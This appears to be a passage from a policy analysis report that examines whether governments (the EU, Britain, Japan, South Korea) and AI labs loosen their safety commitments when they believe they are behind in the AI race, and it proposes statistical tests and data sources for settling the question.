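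EU legislators were still debating the AI Act when ChatGPT's release showed how far ahead American companies were, and they responded by making the Act stricter, with new duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the largest models, by default those trained with more than 10^25 operations (a tenth of California's threshold), must assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure the models and report serious incidents.

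France tried to weaken the EU's AI Act in late 2023 to help domestic firms such as Mistral, a Paris start-up with its own chatbot. The attempt failed, according to GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire*. It is what we would expect if governments loosen rules when they are behind, but the rest of the EU didn't go along with it. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

European officials had good reason to think they were behind. Since 2017, 73% of foundation models (large models that other products build on) had come from the United States and 15% from China, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. But the EU also saw itself as a leader in regulation. The European Commission still claims on its web page *AI Act* that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

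The duties for the largest models also put little burden on European companies, because few trained models near the threshold. The high-risk duties, however, applied to many European manufacturers, banks and employers.

### The Draghi report

Less than six weeks after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024). The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had asked him to write it. Draghi found that American companies received 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%.

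He partly blamed regulation. The EU had about 100 laws aimed at technology companies, many of them designed to prevent harms. He cited the AI Act's extra requirements for the largest general-purpose models as an example. He argued that such rules favor big companies, often foreign ones, because they can afford to comply.

Regulation was only one of several causes in his account. The EU had three of the world's top 50 research institutions, compared with 21 in the US, and companies made commercial use of only about a third of the inventions that European universities patented. Companies that wanted to grow also faced different rules in each member state. Repealing the AI Act would have left most of these problems in place.

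A year later, Draghi said the US had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. He also called for a pause on the rules for high-risk AI, according to Particle News' *Draghi warns EU is falling further behind*. This is the clearest case of an influential European arguing that the EU should relax its AI rules because it was behind. But the rules he wanted to pause apply mostly to companies that use AI in hiring, medicine or machinery, so pausing them would do little to help a European lab catch up with OpenAI.

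### A change of tone in Paris

World leaders met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 for the third in a series of summits that had begun with a focus on safety. IAPP's *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* reported that French President Emmanuel Macron promised simpler rules and said Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". The United States had just repealed its federal rules, which increased pressure on the EU to regulate more lightly, according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*. Macron's phrase suggests he wanted to follow other countries' policies as well as catch up with their technology.

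In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) also promised to cut red tape, but rejected the idea that Europe was late to the AI race. She argued that the race had only begun and that "global leadership is still up for grabs". A politician trying to attract €200 billion of investment would say this whatever she believed, but her public case for lighter rules was that Europe could win, not that it was losing.

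DeepSeek may have made that case more believable. In *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure* (Birchard, 2025), the technology writer Janosch Delcker said that many Europeans took DeepSeek's success with limited resources as a sign that they could do the same. In the race models, a follower has more reason to take risks once it believes it is close enough to catch up. So if DeepSeek affected European policy, it may have done so by making Europeans more hopeful about catching up.

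### The withdrawn liability proposal

On the second day of the summit, the Commission announced plans to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The 2022 proposal would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over technical documents and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm.

People close to the decision gave different explanations for it:

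- The Commission's official reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal.
- Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, said that the purpose was to make Europe more competitive by reducing bureaucracy. Gülen (2025), in *Europe dials back AI rules and officials deny U.S. influence*, reports that the EU denied giving in to American pressure.
- Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, blamed lobbying by technology companies, in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*.

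US Vice President JD Vance's attack on European technology rules at the summit is unlikely to have caused the decision, because the Commission adopted the work programme containing it that same day. Washington's hostility to those rules was already well known, though, and could have influenced the Commission earlier. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects had looked poor even before the summit.

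Virkkunen's account has some support. *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that she pushed strongly for the withdrawal and that the commissioner responsible for the proposal was not fully committed to defending it. The stalled proposal most likely became easy to sacrifice once competitiveness was the priority.

The directive had never become law, so withdrawing it did not loosen an existing rule. The withdrawal may not have helped European companies. Nannini argues in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that it left them to deal with 27 national liability systems, which is hardest for smaller firms.

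### The Digital Omnibus

The EU then changed the AI Act itself. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and lending by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

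The postponement will also have effects after those dates. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before its deadline can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the system's design. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid most of the rules for years.

| Change | Direction | Could missing standards explain it? |
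|---|---|---|
| Postponed the high-risk rules by 12 or 16 months | Loosened | Yes |
| Replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning | Loosened | No |
| Clarified that AI used only for convenience or efficiency doesn't count as having a safety function | Loosened | No |
| Gave the EU's AI Office sole supervision of more systems built by large model developers | Changed who enforces the rules | No |
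| Banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent | Tightened | No |

The new ban covers "nudification" apps, which make realistic nude images of real people, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. It also applies to general image generators that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The Commission's proposal did not include a ban. Legislators added it while European regulators were investigating sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Companies had to comply by 2 December 2026.

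The EU tightened one part of its law in response to an incident, in the same text that loosened other parts. The ban does little to weaken Europe's position in the AI race, because it explicitly leaves companies free to develop the underlying ability to generate images.

### Why did the EU delay its rules?

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) opens its case for the amendments with competitiveness and lighter regulatory burdens, then cites practical problems. Member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the technical standards were not ready. These standards turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate, into something a company can test. Without them, companies would have faced a deadline not knowing how to prove they had complied.

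Competitiveness had almost disappeared from the official reasons by the time the law passed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) opens with 47 explanatory paragraphs. Only one gives competitiveness as a goal, in connection with companies that must follow overlapping rules, and none mentions the United States or China. Legislators attributed the delay to standards and authorities that were not ready on time. Parliament's announcement of the deal, reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, gives much the same reason, as does *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from the standards body Danish Standards.

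That reason deserves some weight, since it was slightly embarrassing for the EU to admit that it had not prepared for its own law. But it can't be the full explanation, because several of the changes had nothing to do with standards. The original Act also let the Commission write technical specifications itself if the standards were late, so the EU did not have to postpone. The Commission had proposed linking the start date to the arrival of standards, but the final law sets fixed dates, so companies will have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early that year.

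European industry had asked for a longer delay. In July 2025 the heads of 40 companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, called for a two-year pause, PYMNTS reported. Most of these companies make chip-making equipment, medical devices and industrial machines, rather than being AI labs hoping to beat OpenAI, and they would have had to apply the high-risk rules to some of their products.

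The amendment's details suggest that they had more influence than Washington. If American pressure had been decisive, the EU would probably have relaxed its duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies. But the amendment did not postpone those duties, which had applied since August 2025. The AI Office's powers to enforce them were due to begin in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The delay to the high-risk rules does benefit American companies, along with everyone else who sells high-risk systems in Europe.

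Fear of falling behind probably contributed by making simplification politically urgent. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) traced the drive to simplify digital rules to Draghi's report. But Europe was just as far behind when it passed the Act, so its position can't explain why it changed course. More likely, Draghi and business leaders persuaded officials that regulation was part of the reason Europe was behind.

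The amendments are also too small to be a serious attempt to catch up. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, about 0.2% of the €200 billion that von der Leyen wanted to raise for AI. The delay could be worth more than those savings if it lets companies launch products sooner. But Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act overregulates, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels only bought itself time. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry groups thought deregulation was moving too slowly and digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

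### Britain's missing bill

In January 2025 the British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, in which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, warned that Britain risked falling behind the US and China.

The 2024 election manifesto of Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and the new Labour government repeated the idea that July. In February 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June, it reported a further delay of at least a year while ministers prepared a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The government had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

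Britain put off a legal tightening it had promised, which is different from loosening an existing rule. If the Guardian was right, the delay had more to do with Britain's relationship with Washington than with its position in the AI race. The government also wanted American technology companies to invest in Britain, which gave it another reason not to annoy them.

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. This government body tests frontier models and researches their dangers. Kyle said it would concentrate on threats such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team with the interior ministry on criminal misuse.

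The new name marked a retreat from work on social harms such as discrimination, and many people took it as a retreat from safety in general. But the institute's work on catastrophic risks seems to have grown. In May 2025 it published a research agenda that included the risk of losing control of AI systems, and in July it launched a £15 million international fund for alignment research. It also continued to test new models, including Kimi K3 in 2026.

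However, testing a model doesn't limit what its developer may do. The institute relies on companies to give it access voluntarily, an arrangement the government had planned to put into law. Britain expanded its safety research, but its promised safety rules stalled. A country that feels behind can expand research more easily than rules because research puts very little burden on companies. Research also gives Britain influence over a technology that is mostly built elsewhere.

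### Japan and South Korea

When Japan's government presented its AI bill in 2025, it said the country needed a law because it was lagging in developing and using AI and because many of its people were worried about the technology. Parliament passed the bill that May.

Japan's law mostly promotes AI. It sets up a national strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and asks companies to cooperate with government policy. If AI violates people's rights, the government can investigate and give advice, but the law has no fines. In early 2024 a team from the governing party had proposed stricter rules, with duties for developers of the most advanced models and penalties for breaking them. The government did not adopt that plan, so Japan chose the lighter of two options while saying that it was behind. This is some evidence that governments loosen safety commitments when they believe they are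 behind, but Japan often prefers guidance to binding rules for new technologies and may have chosen the lighter option anyway.

South Korea was in a similar position but made a different choice. Its government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, which implies that it isn't one yet. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026.

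| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Promoting AI | Promoting AI and building trust in it |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Not required by the AI law | Required |
| Systems with serious effects on people's lives or rights | Government guidance | Risk management and human oversight |
| Most powerful models | No specific duties | Safety duties for models above 10^26 operations that meet other conditions |
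| Fines | None | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

The Korean law is less strict than it looks. Its maximum fine is trivial for a large company, while the EU's can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. When the law took effect, probably no Korean model had passed its threshold for the most powerful models. The Korean government too made concessions to industry, adding the grace period after companies complained that they were not ready.

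Even so, South Korea created binding duties for its own companies. It had more to lose than Japan, because Korean firms such as Naver and LG were building large models and might have benefited from the absence of rules. Domestic events probably explain the difference better than the two countries' positions in the AI race. In 2024 South Korea had a national scandal over sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls and other women, which made labelling and other rules on AI popular. Both governments wanted to catch up, but they reached different conclusions about whether regulation would get in the way.

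### Competing for something other than first place

Countries with no realistic chance of building the best AI have regulated it in different ways. The EU imposed heavy duties and then delayed some of them, South Korea imposed lighter ones, Japan relied mostly on cooperation, and Britain postponed its bill. All four saw themselves as behind, so that belief can't explain why their policies differed.

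These countries are still competing in AI. They want investment, data centers and companies that use AI well, and von der Leyen's speech put more emphasis on using AI in industry than on building the most capable models. A country can achieve this without beating OpenAI, and rules for hospitals and factories affect its success more than rules for frontier labs do. This may be why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but kept its duties for the largest models. Strict rules on frontier labs do little harm to a country that has few of them, though they may cause trouble with the US government.

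The changes in these countries are linked more by timing than by how far behind each country was. Within four days in February 2025, Macron promised to resynchronise with the rest of the world, the Commission dropped its liability proposal and Britain renamed its institute. Their positions hadn't suddenly worsened that week, but all three changes came within a month of the American repeal. This suggests that followers may loosen their rules because the leader has loosened its own. The American example can't be the only cause, though, because the Commission had been moving towards simplification since Draghi's report.

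These countries' rules can still affect the leading American labs, because those labs want to sell there. xAI's safety framework already uses the EU's term "systemic risk". A country that is behind but has a large market can therefore tighten the safety commitments of companies far ahead of its own, as long as it is willing to enforce its law against them.

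## Separating relative standing from other causes

The EU and Britain shelved planned AI rules soon after the American repeal, and OpenAI and Anthropic became more careful after the incidents of summer 2026. Leaders and followers can both react to such events, so a list of actors that loosened their commitments while behind can't show that being behind was the reason. A fair test has to include the cases that went the other way and account for other possible causes of each change.

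### The episodes side by side

The evidence column rates how well the record shows what each actor believed about its position before it acted. An episode fits the claim if an actor that was behind loosened its commitments or one that was ahead tightened them.

| Episode | Perceived standing beforehand | Change | Evidence of standing | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's faster reviews, 2023 | Behind | Loosened | Strong | Yes |
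| Anthropic's first policy, 2023 | Behind | Tightened | Fair | No |
| OpenAI's one-week tests, 2024 | Narrowly ahead | Loosened | Fair | No |
| OpenAI's revised framework, 2025 | Ahead, with a shrinking lead | Loosened | Strong | No |
| Meta's closed model, 2025–26 | Behind | Mostly tightened | Fair | No |
| OpenAI's shelved model, 2026 | Behind in revenue | Tightened | Weak | No |
| Moonshot's data cuts, 2026 | Behind | Tightened | Strong | No |
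| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | Narrowly ahead | Tightened | Fair | Yes |
| US reporting rules, 2023 | Ahead | Tightened | Fair | Yes |
| US repeal and move against state laws, 2025 | Ahead | Loosened | Fair | No |
| US review process and accord, 2026 | Ahead | Tightened slightly | Fair | Yes |
| China's new rules, 2025 | Behind | Tightened | Fair | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Behind | Tightened | Fair | No |
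| EU Digital Omnibus, 2026 | Behind | Mostly loosened | Strong | Yes |
| South Korea's AI law, 2024 | Behind | Tightened | Fair | No |
| Google's dropped weapons pledge | Unknown | Loosened | None | Unclear |
| Google's late safety report | Unknown | Loosened in practice | None | Unclear |
| xAI's missing safety report | Unknown | None | None | Unclear |
| OpenAI's "code red" | Behind for customers only | None known | Strong | Unclear |
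| Anthropic's dropped pause promise | About level | Loosened | Fair | Unclear |
| Meta's return to open weights | Behind in open models | Mixed | Fair | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | Ahead | Tightened | Weak | Unclear |
| China's softened draft | Behind | Tightened less than planned | Fair | Unclear |
| China's export controls | Unknown | Proposed tightening | Weak | Unclear |
| EU's withdrawn liability proposal | Behind | Dropped a proposal | Fair | Unclear |
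| Britain's missing bill | Behind | Put off a promised law | Fair | Unclear |
| Japan's AI law | Behind | Chose the milder option | Strong | Unclear |

Five of the 15 episodes with a clear verdict fit the claim. Trailing actors loosened their commitments in two of nine cases, and leaders did so in three of six.

Six of the unclear episodes fit the claim more than they contradict it: SB 53, Meta's return to open weights, China's softened draft, the EU's liability proposal, Britain's bill and Japan's law. Even if all six counted as fits, the claim would hold in 11 of 21 episodes, about half.

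The rival explanations can also be tried on the 15 clear episodes:

| Explanation | Fits | Goes against | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived standing | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Close race | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Copying | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Politics, incidents, thresholds | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The close-race explanation fits four cases: Google's faster reviews, both OpenAI loosenings and the American changes of 2025. It does not fit OpenAI's shelved model, Moonshot's cuts, Anthropic's delay, the American measures of 2026 or China's new rules, which were all tightenings made while the gap was small or shrinking. Anthropic's dropped pause promise would be a fifth fitting case if evenly matched competitors counted.

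Copying could explain a change when a rival or another government had already made a similar one, as the EU had before South Korea passed its law. It does not explain Anthropic's first policy, the EU AI Act, Moonshot's cuts or the American repeal, because no comparable lab or government had done the same before them.

The spread of competitor clauses is further evidence of copying. The six companies that Williams and colleagues identified were in very different positions, yet all adopted or broadened their clauses within about six months. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks then, so they may have been working on the same problem at the same time.

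Politics, incidents and thresholds get the highest score, but the score overstates how much they explain, because in hindsight one can find an election, an accident or a worrying test result shortly before almost any decision. They clearly fail to explain only two cases, Google's faster reviews and OpenAI's one-week tests, where the obvious trigger was a competitor.

### Telling the other causes apart

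A change of governing party is the easiest cause to check, because parties usually announce their plans before taking power. If party drives policy, policy should change when a new party takes power and stay the same when the country's relative standing changes under the same government. Neither a change of party nor a loss of standing explains the slight tightening of US policy in 2026, because it happened under the same president and while the US lead was shrinking.

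Investors can push a lab to loosen its commitments whether it is ahead or behind. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that labs would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient. They argued that the people who fund billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. If so, labs that depend on outside money would loosen their commitments before raising funds, even when they are ahead. Google DeepMind, which has a rich parent company, would keep its commitments even when it is behind. For governments, the sign of lobbying is an amendment that closely matches particular companies' requests.

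A lab has a reason to loosen a particular safety limit when that limit is about to constrain its models. Gallagher reports that a week after xAI finalised its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit didn't apply to that model. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit. According to Zhu, xAI replaced the numerical limit in June 2026 with a general promise to judge whether risks were acceptable.

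To separate the effect of nearing a capability threshold from the effect of falling behind, a researcher could look at which rules a lab weakens and when. A lab worried about a threshold would likely weaken the rules its next model would trigger, while a lab worried about its rivals would likely weaken any rule that slows it down. If the threshold is the cause, a follower that reaches it a year after the leader would likely loosen its rules then, rather than when it falls behind.

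Serious incidents push everyone towards caution, so separating the causes depends on who reacts most. If relative standing matters, leaders should tighten more than followers after the same accident. If fear of a repeat matters, the lab whose model caused the accident should tighten most. OpenAI's reaction to the Hugging Face breach doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because OpenAI was both near the front and responsible for the breach.

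New laws can make a lab's voluntary commitments look weaker when the lab has only moved some of them to another document. Zhu found that Anthropic's February 2026 revision moved its security-audit commitments into a separate document written for legal compliance. Comparing all of a lab's binding and voluntary documents before and after a revision would reveal such moves. But they made up only 8 of the 230 weakenings in Zhu's dataset, so they can't explain the general trend.

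A law can also give a company a reason to do less. Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve, and said it was aligning its schedule with regulatory obligations. If the law caused such changes, we would not expect companies it does not cover to make them at the same time.

Finally, a lab may change a rule because it learned that the rule was badly designed. Anthropic used to require a full assessment whenever a model was notably more capable, defined as a fourfold rise in effective computing power, or after six months of improvements. It now reports at fixed intervals instead. This explanation is more believable if the lab documented the problem before its rivals caught up, and if the new rule serves the same purpose as the old one.

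Yet most changes to existing commitments weakened them. If labs were only fixing random mistakes, about half of the fixes would have made rules stricter. The first drafts may have been too ambitious on average, but that is different from claiming that particular rules didn't work.

### When the lead comes from cutting safety

A lab can get ahead by cutting safety. Suppose two labs are level and one saves three months by skipping tests. A comparison made afterwards would show that the leading lab had been less careful than the one behind it. That would seem to refute the claim that labs loosen safety commitments when they believe they are falling behind, even if the leading lab had skipped the tests because it feared losing.

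Safety grades from a single moment can't show whether leading makes a lab careful. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave its best grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which also build the most capable models. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI, which were further back, all failed. Leading may have made the top labs more careful, but they also have more money for safety teams, and a reputation for safety may help a lab hire the researchers who put it in front.

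Labs' explanations don't show whether a reason came before a decision, because a company can find one afterward. In February 2026, Google released an updated reasoning mode with a much higher score on a standard test. Gallagher reports that when asked for new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had done more. A week later, Google released a new model, which suggests that the updated mode had already been running on it. Because Google changed its explanation when asked again, that explanation is weak evidence of its motive.

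### The cases that nobody reports

News outlets report when a safety policy is loosened, but not when it stays the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) based its headline on a safety index that also recorded Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth. The article mentioned Meta's improvement, but few people would remember the story for it.

Five of the twelve companies in Zhu's collection had issued no new version of their framework by September 2026: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA. None of them was competing to build the most capable model. They were behind the leaders but did not change their commitments, at least on paper, and none appears in the table of episodes.

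Other trailing labs never published a safety framework that they could later loosen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed the Seoul commitments without publishing one, including Mistral and the Chinese firms Minimax and Zhipu. A study of framework revisions would leave these companies out, though they may be less careful than labs that weakened theirs.

Some loosening also goes unnoticed. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with an edited file under the same version number. Zhu found that the original covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, and that the new file dropped the word "match". The new file would therefore not cover a Meta model that only matched its rivals. Meta was clearly behind by that summer, so this case may support the claim.

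### How little 15 cases can settle

A sign test calculates how often chance alone would give a count at least as lopsided as the real one, assuming that perceived standing has no effect and each episode is as likely to fit the claim as not. With 15 episodes, 11 fits would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.12 and 12 would give about 0.035, so a single disputed episode could move the result across the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The actual count of five gives about 0.30, so it doesn't show that the opposite of the claim is true either.

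The test also assumes that the episodes are independent, which they are not. Three concern American federal policy, three concern OpenAI, and several of the 2026 episodes followed the same incidents. If the 15 episodes contained only as much information as eight independent cases, even seven fits out of eight would give a p-value of 0.07. The count also depends on how the episodes are divided. Splitting the American changes of 2025 into three episodes and those of 2026 into two would add two misfits and one fit without adding any information.

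Most revisions weaken a framework, whichever lab makes them, so the share of trailing labs' revisions that do so should be compared with the share for all labs, not with 50%. If 75% of all revisions weaken a framework and rank makes no difference, there is a 69% chance that at least 11 of 15 revisions by trailing labs would do so.

More cases would help, but if the claim were right in 65% of episodes, a researcher would need about 85 independent episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting the pattern.

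### A better test

A panel study follows the same actors over many periods, including those in which they change nothing. For labs, it could use half-years and estimate this equation:

ΔC(i,t) = β × G(i,t−1) + θ × X(i,t−1) + a(i) + d(t) + u(i,t)

- ΔC(i,t) is the change in the strength of lab i's commitments during half-year t. It is positive if the lab tightened them.
- G(i,t−1) is how many months behind its best rival the lab believed it was at the end of the previous half-year. It is negative if the lab thought it was ahead.
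- β is the change in commitments that goes with each extra month behind. The claim predicts that β is negative.
- X(i,t−1) stands for other causes that differ between labs, such as how close a lab's models were to a danger threshold and how soon it needed to raise money. θ measures their effects.
- a(i) is the actor effect, the lab's usual tendency to tighten or loosen.
- d(t) is the period effect, which covers anything that moved all labs together, such as an election or a famous accident.
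- u(i,t) is whatever remains unexplained.

For example, suppose commitments are scored out of 100 and β is −0.5. If a lab fell four months further behind, its score would fall two points over the next half-year, compared with what is usual for that lab and with what other labs did over the same period.

Using the gap from the previous period ensures that a cut made now didn't cause it. However, the lab may have planned or started the cut before the gap appeared.

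Using a single β also requires assuming that being a month behind loosens commitments exactly as much as being a month ahead tightens them. It would be better to replace G with two variables, months behind and months ahead, each set to zero when it doesn't apply. The claim predicts a negative effect for months behind and a positive one for months ahead. The close-race explanation predicts that both are positive, because a wider gap in either direction relieves the pressure. Distant followers would therefore be the most useful cases for distinguishing the two explanations.

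If every lab copies the others within the same half-year, the period effect makes the copying look like a shared event. To detect copying, researchers would need the exact dates of revisions and evidence of who moved first.

### What existing data could supply

Zhu's dataset is the best starting point for measuring changes in commitments. The twelve companies provide 47 half-years of data up to late 2026, counting each company from the first half-year that began after it published a framework. They issued new versions of their frameworks in only 13 of these. The other 34 are useful because news reports miss periods without changes, but 13 half-years with changes are few for estimating so many effects.

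Grouping Zhu's companies by position gives a rough answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened, removed or relocated 156 of the 188 existing commitments they changed, or 83%. Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI did so for 74 of 118, or 63%. If new commitments count as tightenings, the shares fall to 59% and 35%.

The leaders loosened more than the followers, the opposite of what the claim predicts. Much of the difference is due to Anthropic, and without it the gap in the first comparison narrows to 75% against 63%. The leaders also reached their danger thresholds first, and some followers' original frameworks were so undemanding that there was little to weaken.

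These counts give every commitment equal weight. A researcher could instead score each version with the 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which rated Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%. METR's simpler comparison records which of nine elements, such as conditions for halting development, each framework contained as of December 2025. Repeating METR's comparison would show when a lab deleted an element, but not when it changed "must" to "may".

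The Future of Life Institute's index covers conduct as well as documents, and includes companies without a framework. Between its winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, grades fell for one of the three leading labs and three of the five others it had graded before, while Meta's grade rose. This slightly supports the claim. But the later edition had a new reviewer and two new indicators, and OpenAI's grade fell because it scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the summer's incidents.

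Trackers of policy edits can show when a policy changed and catch unannounced changes. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, logs changes to safety policies on its Watchtower site. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms, but many of its entries concern privacy policies and terms of service. Neither provides a ready-made measure of how strong a commitment is.

Studies of compliance could show whether labs keep their promises when they fall behind. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. But they counted only companies' own disclosures through the end of 2024, so a zero may reflect missing disclosure rather than a broken promise. They also scored each company only once, which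 can't show whether compliance changed over time. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that most of the 16 Seoul signatories had missed some part of their pledge by February 2025, but this too is a single assessment.

Data on governments are more limited. The AGORA collection of AI laws leans towards recent American ones and leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. A country could look inactive in AGORA only because nobody had added its laws yet.

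The largest gap is that none of these datasets records what labs believe about their rivals. The Future of Life Institute already sends companies a 35-question survey, which five of nine answered in 2026. The institute could also ask how many months ahead of or behind its rivals each company thinks it is. Some companies would slant their answers, but answers given before they next revise their safety commitments would still be better evidence than explanations offered afterwards.
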